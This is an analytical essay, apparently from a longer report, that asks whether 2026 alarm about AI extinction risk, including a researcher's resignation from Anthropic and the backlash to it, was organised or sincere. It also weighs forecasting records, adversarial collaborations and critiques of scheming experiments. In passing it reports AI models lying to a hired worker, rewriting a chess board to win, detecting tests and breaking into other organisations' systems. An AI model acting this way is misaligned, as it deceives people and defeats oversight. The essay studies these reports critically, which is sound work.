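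The scientists involved could all have been honest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a simulation to explain how. If an old treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one for 60%, and many honest teams each try the new one on ten patients, about 17% of the teams will see fewer than five recoveries by chance. Someone who wants to protect the old treatment can send only those results to policymakers, without faking or funding any research.

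In the simulation, policymakers heard from some scientists directly and also received the selected results. In many versions, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. The policymakers were harder to fool when they listened to more scientists. Weatherall and colleagues also found that journalists who try to be fair to both sides can have a similar effect without meaning to.

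The simulated policymakers accept each result without considering why someone sent it to them. A real policymaker who knew that a cigarette company had picked the studies could ask to see the rest. Concealing the sponsor does harm even when every study is genuine, because it hides the reason to suspect that others were left out.

A safety group could mislead people in the same way by circulating only the most alarming experiments, and an AI company could do so by circulating only the reassuring ones. But the tobacco companies also promoted doubts that their own research had given them reason to reject. Making that charge against AI safety's funders would require similar evidence, such as documents in which the funders privately dismiss the danger.

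### Plans that anyone can read

AI safety groups often announce their media plans. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a journalist and media strategist who had started a podcast about extinction from AI. The Center's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* promises emotional video advertisements, work with influencers, press placements, and new podcasts that appeal to humour and "parental instinct". This is media strategy because a named organisation was spreading a view it openly held. The plan also includes "grassroots community engagement", which would become astroturfing only if the resulting local groups hid the Center's role.

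People in AI safety also discuss media tactics in public. In a post on a forum for effective altruists, a journalist urged them to talk to reporters, since a single quotation is often enough to connect a story about AI with existential risk. The journalist's example was a news report about a suicide linked to ChatGPT, in which an anonymous former OpenAI employee described the race between companies. The journalist advised them to say only true things and warned that company press officers would shape the coverage if they didn't speak to reporters. One reader still found the advice cynical. A newspaper reader can't tell that a source has followed such advice, but this matters little for one accurate quotation. It would matter more if ten people who had all read the same post called a reporter, and the reporter took their calls as a sign of spontaneous alarm.

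The founder of a group that informs the public about existential risk reported, in a debate about messaging on another forum, that a leading AI professor appearing in a trusted news outlet seems to persuade people best. The founder recommended getting Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell into the biggest media as often as possible. Each appearance could be entirely honest without adding to the number of experts who share their view.

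A campaigner in the same debate remarked that looking spontaneous helps a movement, although organisers have almost always done preparatory work. Walker likewise calls the spontaneous grassroots movement something of a myth. Such preparation is ordinary politics, but organisers who deliberately hide it move closer to astroturfing.

A uniform message can arise without central control. One forum member described a programme that trained dozens of online creators in AI safety, exercised little control over what they said, and even let them avoid the subject. Many of them reportedly ended up saying that AI will kill everyone. If this account is right, the creators were repeating what they had learned together.

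### When do effective words become misleading?

A short or frightening message can be accurate. Sherman said that human extinction from AI means "quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". That is what extinction would involve, but the sentence includes no probability, and many listeners will take it as a forecast. If Ben said this, listeners would get a fair idea of how worried he is, since he puts the risk at 50%, but if Ana said it, they probably wouldn't guess that she puts it at 1%. She could prevent that mistake by adding her estimate, and if she would rather they didn't know it, she is relying on the mistake.

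Survey numbers can mislead readers about how many people agree. One participant in the messaging debate wanted the public to know that the median AI expert sees a 5–10% chance of extinction. That claim leaves out severe disempowerment, which AI Impacts also asked about. An opponent would misuse the University College London survey of researchers' greatest worries just as badly by announcing that 97% of researchers aren't worried about extinction.

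Another forum commenter proposed deliberate exaggeration. When the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025, the commenter argued, the whole community should have said that everyone would probably die, and left the caveats until the public was paying attention. The commenter complained that this never happened because members had insisted on stating their doubts. Many members would have had to say something they didn't believe, since most leaders in the 2026 summit survey put the risk at 50% or less. Reporters wouldn't have seen the members' disagreements, and would have had good reason to describe a consensus.

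## Were the alarm after Jacob Coxon's resignation and the backlash to it organised?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI, critics said that the AI safety community had staged the alarm that followed. An advocate of AI safety then accused the critics of running a campaign of their own. Both sides did some planning, as almost everyone in politics does, but astroturfing also requires a hidden organiser, and there is little evidence of one on either side.

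### The first two weeks

Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a huge body of text, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September, California time. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, he had never posted on the site before or spoken publicly about his fears.

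Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race, but didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but thought they must build such systems first because no rival would be as responsible.

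By the next morning Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade" and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

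Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, not people, so someone who sees a post three times can add three to the total. paddo put the count at 169 million on 13 September, and *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) put it at 173 million on the 25th, so nearly all the views came in the first five days.

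Politicians reacted quickly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg also lists Senator Bernie Sanders's work on a bill to pause AI development among the reactions, but according to Common Dreams, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced that bill the week before Coxon resigned.

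Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he largely agreed with Coxon but also set out how the company would go on developing AI, according to paddo. President Trump rejected an international slowdown, and his officials began attacking effective altruism.

### What Coxon's colleagues confirmed

Hubinger, Marks and Benton are good witnesses to what people at Anthropic believe, because they work there and Hubinger's admission about the missing plan could have embarrassed the company just before its expected stock market listing. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, supports their account. He thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure they are a majority. He has no reason to exaggerate how many people fear complete extinction, since he considers the chance of it too low to be worth discussing.

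The three replies add much less to the case that AI might kill everyone. Safety researchers at one company read the same work and talk to one another, so their estimates are not independent. Marks's remark about senior employees can also be read in two ways. People may grow more worried as they learn more about AI. Or Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI to start a company they presented as more safety-minded, may have given senior jobs to people who were already worried.

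The claim also changed as people repeated it. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, roughly four years away. Hubinger's "next decade" most naturally means the ten years to 2036. paddo summarised Hubinger as putting the risk at over 10% "this decade", which shortens his timeframe by more than half.

Some writers treated the size of the audience as agreement. Lichtenberg wrote that more than 100 million accounts on X were showing that politicians could now safely discuss an AI apocalypse. But a view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. When The Algorithmic Bridge counted 140 million views, the post had a little over 700,000 likes, or about one for every 200 views. Most of the people who liked it had not examined any AI system.

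### The shares he gave up

Coxon wrote that the fears he described were "not a marketing stunt", answering the suspicion that an AI company looks more valuable if its product sounds powerful enough to end the world. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said that he had joined Anthropic four months earlier and that employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed for six months. He therefore left without any. If he had stayed until November, he would have owned part of a company that, according to Nolan, hoped to list its shares as early as mid-October at a value that could approach $2 trillion.

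A costly act is evidence of sincerity if sincere people are more likely to do it than insincere ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Coxon is sincere. If one in ten sincere people would give up the shares, but only one in a hundred insincere people would, then learning that he gave them up should raise that to about 91%.

Coxon's decision to give up the shares should not change her estimate of the danger, because he acted on what he believed and would have done the same if his belief were false. Similarly, Christ did not return in October 1844, although some followers of the American preacher William Miller had been sure enough that he would to leave their crops in the fields.

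If an insider sacrifices so much because he has seen something alarming, the evidence is what he saw, and readers can ask him to describe it. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said that models can now detect when someone is testing them, and that researchers see this every day. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Other researchers can check his claim, so it is better evidence about the danger than the shares he lost.

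The shares don't prove his sincerity beyond doubt either. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but this doesn't answer a critic who thinks that talk of doom raises the value of every AI company. A government-imposed slowdown seems more likely to lower the value of his OpenAI shares, in which case he was speaking against his own interest. He also became famous, which some people want more than money. But he could hardly have counted on that, because earlier researchers who resigned with similar warnings had drawn far smaller audiences.

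Staying at the company is not evidence of insincerity. Hubinger thinks the danger is high and kept his job. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger and Coxon disagree about whether it is right to keep building a dangerous technology because less careful people would build it anyway.

### Who planned what?

The claims that someone organised the alarm come mainly from four sources: Lambert's newsletter; a 15 September post by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards building human-level AI; a 24 September report in the technology publication Pirate Wires; and Wang's October article in the Stanford Review. The table lists their claims, with the best supported first.

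| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal before he posted | Interconnects | Lambert's statement, which the Journal could confirm or deny |
| He belonged to the AI safety community before he worked for an AI company, and received a grant | Goertzel | A named critic's account of his past |
| The public relations firm DEY. booked his interviews | Pirate Wires | Unnamed sources |
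| DEY. booked another AI safety figure in advance, to coincide with his announcement | Pirate Wires | One unnamed source |
| He asked AI safety groups to spread his posts | Interconnects | Lambert's suspicion |
| Effective altruists exploited his resignation as part of a premeditated effort | Wang | Largely personal and financial links |

People who resign in protest often give one newspaper the story first. If Coxon did so, he planned his announcement, but he also put his name to it, so readers knew who was speaking. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon also told AI safety groups about his plan in group chats, perhaps on the same morning, and asked them to help spread the posts. That is plausible, since an unknown account needs help finding its first readers, but it is only a guess. Lambert also thinks nobody,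 including Coxon, expected the posts to spread so widely. He disagrees with Coxon about extinction and considers the whole episode bad for AI, so his view that Coxon acted in good faith carries more weight than a friend's would.

Goertzel's claims are relevant to Coxon's independence, although a past grant doesn't show that anyone paid him to resign. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* says he became a "notable independent AI critic literally overnight". He was independent of the companies he had left, but apparently not of the community whose fears he expressed. This is why Jarvis wanted the Journal to explain his background.

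*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), on the conservative forum Free Republic, copies the post in which Pirate Wires announced its findings. According to that post, Coxon insisted he wasn't working with any third-party organisations, but sources said DEY., which represents many prominent people in AI safety, was booking his interviews. The post includes no reply from Coxon or DEY.

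It also gives no date for his denial. If Coxon denied having help on 9 September and took on a press agent a few days later, when he was presumably getting many interview requests, he told the truth. If DEY. was already working for him when he made the denial, he misled people about his helpers, though not necessarily about his beliefs.

The more serious claim is that DEY. "preemptively booked" Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for interviews that overlapped with Coxon going public. If this is right, the firm knew about the resignation beforehand. Viewers who saw both men that week might have taken Soares for an independent expert reacting to the news, when one firm had arranged both appearances. But the claim comes from a single source whom readers cannot question. Pirate Wires also wrote about "safetyists" and a "panic stirred up by Jacob", so it had clearly taken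 a side. Dated emails or booking records would show when DEY. began work, and the firm could release them.

Even if the whole report is accurate, it describes a man who expressed his own view under his own name but hid his press agent. That misleads people, but much less than government agents posing as ordinary voters. The resignation would be much closer to astroturfing if DEY. or one of its clients had planned it and concealed their part. Pirate Wires hints at this by asking who is "behind" the alarm, but doesn't say in its announcement that anyone other than Coxon planned his departure.

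Wang makes the broadest claim on the weakest evidence, alleging a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown by exploiting the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Coxon's resignation. Much of the argument consists of tracing connections. For example, Page Hedley, a leader of the nonprofit Guidelight, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. Another leader, Steven Adler, donated in April to a political fund that gets most of its money from a group whose main funder is Anthropic. Adler also used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute, but that institute promotes technological progress, so the connection is poor evidence of a plan to slow AI down.

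Guidelight helped to organise the July letter, and its leaders' ties are worth knowing. But the field has only a few thousand people, who share employers, funders and conferences, so a researcher could connect almost any two of them in three or four steps. To show that the links are evidence of organisation, Wang would need to find fewer of them among members who did not campaign for a slowdown.

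Wang also points to the speed of the response in Congress. Two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill. Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's. Someone had probably drafted much of this legislation beforehand, but politicians often keep a bill ready until events draw attention to it. The donations are a fair reason to ask whether Anthropic influenced the bills, but they don't show that it had anything to do with the resignation seven weeks later of Coxon, who accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

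### Why this resignation spread

Planning may explain why the Journal had a story ready, but not why Coxon's posts received 169 million views. Two nonprofits, more than a thousand signers and Anthropic's chief executive backed "Pacing the Frontier", yet by Lichtenberg's account the political response to it did not match the response to Coxon. If the community's organisers could produce such a reaction at will, they would presumably have done so in July.

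Lichtenberg compares Coxon with earlier researchers who resigned. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was timing. Public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of Americans in two polls opposed having one nearby. People who already resented AI companies were more willing to believe the worst about them.

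This probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Most people had turned against data centres well before the July letter, and worry about electricity bills is very different from fear of extinction. A researcher could test the idea by checking whether searches for Coxon's name rose more in places with a data centre dispute than in similar places without one.

Lambert gives more weight to what AI had done. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground, which he thinks the events of 2026 had dried out. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Just before Coxon posted, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for steps to slow the race towards self-improving AI. On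 the same day as Coxon's posts, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. Lambert admits that the combination looks like a well-executed campaign. But nobody could have scheduled all of it, and some of it gave people good reasons to take the warning more seriously than they would have in 2024.

Coxon's message was also simpler. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but Leike's best-known line was a complaint that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Lambert says that "fear sells", and a complaint about a company's priorities is less frightening than a report that its staff think everyone may die.

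Once the posts had spread widely, their popularity could make them spread further. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's concept of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. Such a cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts happened to share a post first. It can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Leike or Sharma. Johnston cites polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than in the whole previous year, but this doesn't show which side people took.

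The engineer Bryan Cantrill blames experts who frighten people with less knowledge. In his essay "The contagion of fear", which Willison quotes, Cantrill recalls how his own youthful mistakes caused needless panic among less technical peers. He argues that specialists must not abuse the public's trust by speaking outside their field. Coxon mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons", but Cantrill notes that Coxon is not an expert on either, "nor, for that matter, on extinction". Cantrill wants a biologist to assess the bioweapons claim.

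That is a reasonable demand, and it would apply equally to critics who dismiss the danger without being biologists. Cantrill's account describes how fear could pass from AI researchers to the public, but it doesn't explain why the researchers are afraid. Lambert suggests that living among people with a "religious energy" distorts the judgement of staff at AI companies, which would mean they pick up the fear from those around them. This is hard to test because the same staff also see the newest models before anyone else. A study could help separate the two influences by comparing new employees' estimates of the risk before they join, after they see the unreleased models, and after a year among their colleagues.

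### Government officials join the backlash

The administration's part in the backlash was public. In mid-September an account belonging to the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. Around the same time, Trump called fears of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX". Forlini also quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained that its "sanctimonious rhetoric" served to "strong arm" the military, a different grievance from the one about extinction warnings.

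Forlini notes that the administration is rarely united on AI, so its sudden agreement is striking. But officials who serve one president are supposed to coordinate, and these officials spoke under their own names. Their motives were also known. Forlini reports that the administration feared falling behind China and hurting a stock market that AI shares had lifted.

It is unclear how well the attacks worked. Johnston thinks they were working in many ways, and mentions that the White House joined in. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown after the attacks began, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Both could be right, since officials and the public may have moved in opposite directions.

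### Was the backlash a campaign?

Johnston investigated whether the criticism was earnest scepticism or a coordinated effort by the AI industry and its political allies. With the help of AI tools, he used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were spreading the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned and rose sharply afterwards. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" also contributed to the rise, and probably drew attention to METR.

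He found that much of the activity came from a web of accounts with ties to the industry or the White House:

- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with industry ties
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and which Johnston describes as a "dark-money group", meaning that it doesn't reveal its donors
- the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work
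- the All-In podcast, which has ties to the White House and to Innovation Council Action
- the White House itself

Johnston also names active critics with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few critics were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses fears about AI as industry hype. His argument reflects badly on the companies as well as the safety community, so an industry campaign is unlikely to have recruited him.

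The analysis shows that organised interests took part, but it can't show how much of the backlash they were responsible for. Keyword searches for an attack find the people who made it, and a few dozen accounts can't represent all the critics. Suppose 10,000 people criticised AI safety that month, and 50 of them had industry ties. If each of the 50 posted 40 times and everyone else posted once, the 50 would have written only about a sixth of the posts, but an analyst who picked the 50 busiest accounts would find only people with industry ties.

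Johnston also had no comparison group. If he had run the same search on people who praised Coxon, he would probably have found many accounts with ties to safety nonprofits and their funders, and a similar jump after 8 September. Software can flag members of Congress as a coordinated campaign when they are all responding to the same speech, and it can do the same with critics responding to the same resignation. The evidence of coordination would be stronger if the industry-linked accounts had reacted faster than other critics or used the same unusual phrases before anyone else, and stronger still if there were messages giving them instructions.

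Johnston describes the two sides differently. He calls the growing support for AI safety a "preference cascade", in which people reveal opinions they had been hiding once they see others do so, but he calls the growing criticism a "backlash campaign". Both began within days of the same event, and both included paid advocates as well as people with no known stake. Johnston does acknowledge that well-funded groups promote the warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

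He is also an advocate. He works at The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies and publishes Model Republic, where his analysis appeared, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). His interest doesn't make his tweet counts wrong, and Pirate Wires' dislike of "safetyists" doesn't make its sources wrong, but someone with no stake should repeat the work in both cases.

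Most of the groups Johnston names posted openly, so their part in the backlash was media strategy. Alliance for the Future hides its donors. If they are AI companies, it comes closer to astroturfing, because readers can't tell whose interests it serves. Johnston also lists commentators with uncertain links to the industry. If a company paid any of them to post and they concealed it, that would be astroturfing, but an uncertain link is not evidence of payment.

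An incident from April 2026 shows that concealment happens in arguments about AI. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. The email gave the title of his supposedly unwritten article and offered only a written interview, with loaded questions. Calvin passed it to Johnston, who concluded that AI had probably written it. Plagiarism Today reports that the site had ties to a public relations firm. If the reporter was invented, that was a plainer deception than anything either side has proved about September. But the incident happened five months before Coxon resigned, and it isn't evidence of who, if anyone, organised the reaction to him.

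## What evidence would separate a sincere consensus from a community echo?

The alarm of September 2026 could have been an echo even if nobody organised it. Members of the AI safety community may be sincere and still be repeating the judgement of a few people they trust. Asking them wouldn't establish whether they are, because some people defer without realising it. An outsider can look for signs of an echo in the community's forecasting record, its arguments with sceptics, the quality of its experiments, the views of people who came to the subject from outside the community, and its response to new evidence.

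A group can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, if everyone in a village repeats the forecasts of one excellent meteorologist, their forecasts will be accurate but not independent.

### Did the forecasts come true?

People who understand a technology should forecast its progress better than people who don't. A group that mainly repeats its own fears should forecast worse, usually by expecting too much progress too soon.

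The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts' fields included climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so as a group they only roughly represent the AI safety community. The superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other, mostly without success. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

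The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. AI improved faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
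| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Suppose a reader in 2022 thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress better. If the four results were independent, they would shift the odds to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single result, which would shift the odds to between 2 and 4 to 1.

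Even that advantage may not come from a better understanding of AI. Experts also expected more of green technology than superforecasters did, but were less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect too much of their own technology, and in AI this happened to make their forecasts more accurate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

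Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern in forecasts from the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous challenges in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

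Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made the same mistake. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027.

The scenario AI 2027, whose model one community member had dismissed as made-up numbers, did comparatively well. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd reports that events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. This record is hard to reconcile with the charge that members were simply repeating hype, although a crude model can be right by luck.

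Todd belongs to the community and was partly assessing his own work. However, many of the forecasts he scored came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which set the questions beforehand, so he couldn't have written the questions to suit his conclusion. He also admits his revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may prove too high. He found that the leaders of AI companies, who have the most obvious financial reason to exaggerate, were only slightly too optimistic.

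None of this establishes a probability of extinction. The Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance should put the overall risk at 4%. If recent events, such as an AI's mathematics score, raise her estimate of the chance of rapid progress to 75%, the overall risk doubles to 8%. But she has learned nothing about whether the 10% is right, because a mathematics score doesn't show what a very capable AI would do to people.

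The tournament's results support this caution. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The analysis could have missed a modest link, because it used only 38 questions, many about unlikely events that did not happen. But for now, nobody can use the scores to tell whose estimate of extinction risk deserves more trust.

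### What happened when members argued with sceptics?

If the community's evidence is good, capable sceptics who spend weeks studying it should move towards the community's view. Members who are only repeating one another may struggle to defend their reasons or understand objections.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a project in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. Over eight weeks, 22 people read, made forecasts and debated online and on video calls. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would do most to change their minds. The institute published the findings in 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

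| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
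| When AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The estimates hardly converged, and many participants said that the small changes in their views had not come from the arguments. Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well. One reader noticed, though, that the sceptics had left out the point the concerned group put first, that human survival requires many things to go right.

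The two groups' starting points explain more. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the thought that when a more intelligent species arrives, others often die out, as large mammals did on most continents. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. That equals nearly eight of the independent witnesses in the dam example, each of whom doubles the odds. Two people who start this far apart can respond reasonably to every argument and still disagree widely after eight weeks.

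Recruitment probably widened the gap. The Institute wanted people who strongly disagreed, so it left out those in the middle. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism suggested the concerned participants, who may have had more settled opinions than most people who worry about AI.

Such stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

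Community echo could also have contributed on either side. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers can be sensible, as Coady argued, but it means that neither group's 11 estimates amount to 11 independent opinions.

The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter suggested this was because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the future will be different, while someone who expects more of the same can point to history. Another agreed that this was probably true, but thought that if an argument can't move clever people with a good forecasting record even to 1% or 2%, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the usual unreliability of long arguments about the future. Concerned participants also have more at stake personally, because if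 they are right they may be among the most important people in history. This is a fair challenge, although the superforecasters' record is least impressive on AI progress.

More facts about the next few years may not settle the dispute over AI risk. Resolving one of the best cruxes the participants found would close only about 5% of the gap on average. *Why They Disagree*, which analysed debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, classified the speakers' premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. It traced the dispute over existential risk largely to causal premises about whether designers can control what emerges in a complex system. Evidence on that question would be more useful than another benchmark score.

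The concerned group could explain and defend its view, which people who were only repeating it would have found difficult. But the group had no evidence strong enough to compel a careful outsider to agree.

### Do the experiments survive outside scrutiny?

Much of the evidence about how dangerous AI might behave comes from experiments on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want. If the community's confidence comes from good evidence, the results of these experiments should hold up when other scientists examine them. In a community echo, papers can repeat weak results from earlier papers because everyone already expects them to be true.

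*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers who had raised the animals like children collected such stories and became convinced that apes could learn language. Then Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for the same result, recorded every exchange between his chimp, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was a 16-sign request for an orange. After Terrace published his results, the field lost its funding.

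Summerfield and colleagues found four similar weaknesses in research on scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** A famous story has GPT-4 hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lying to him about being blind. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.
- **Missing comparisons.** In one study, models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to. This may show only that models follow instructions.
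- **Unclear theory.** Researchers give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and shutting itself down, and treat its wavering as sinister. A model that wavered between two desserts would be doing much the same thing, and nobody would worry.
- **Loaded language.** One paper used forms of the word "pretend" 137 times, although it is unclear what pretence means for a system that can play any role.

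They also note that a small set of overlapping authors from a "tight-knit community" wrote most of the papers, which creates a risk of groupthink. But they don't measure groupthink, and the risk alone doesn't show that it occurred. They work at Britain's AI Security Institute and want better experiments because they take the risk from AI seriously. They accept some of the results, including one in which a model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a stronger program.

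A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it, including the need for better comparisons. But the researcher argued that the right standard depends on the experiment's purpose. Comparisons are essential for estimating how often a model misbehaves. One clear demonstration may be enough to show that a model is capable of something sophisticated, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a model always follows its rules.

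The researcher rejected the complaint about language, arguing that if a model can play a character with beliefs and desires, it is natural to describe the character in those terms, and that users mostly meet one character, the default assistant. Another forum member added that deceiving someone means getting them to believe what you don't believe, so nobody can define deception without mentioning beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues could accept both points and still ask researchers to show that the model held the true belief while it stated the false one.

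Later work repeats parts of the critique, but it may not be independent support. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) also lists a lack of hypotheses and confusion between what models can do and what they tend to do, but it cites the same single source for both points. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a review of 445 AI evaluations in many fields, which found vague concepts, weak scoring and exaggerated claims. Researchers at the AI Security Institute helped with that review too.

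The review suggests that poor methods are common throughout AI, so they are not good evidence of an echo in AI safety specifically. Weak methods can also lead to a true conclusion. Barry Marshall was right that bacteria cause stomach disease, but when he infected himself to show it, his experiment had one subject and no comparison group.

The critique gives readers a reason not to count each paper on scheming as a separate finding, because several share authors, set-ups and possible flaws. The researcher's reply is a good sign, since members of an echo chamber would have dismissed the critics as ignorant or hostile. It would be a better sign if another team repeated the best-known experiments with the comparisons the critics asked for.

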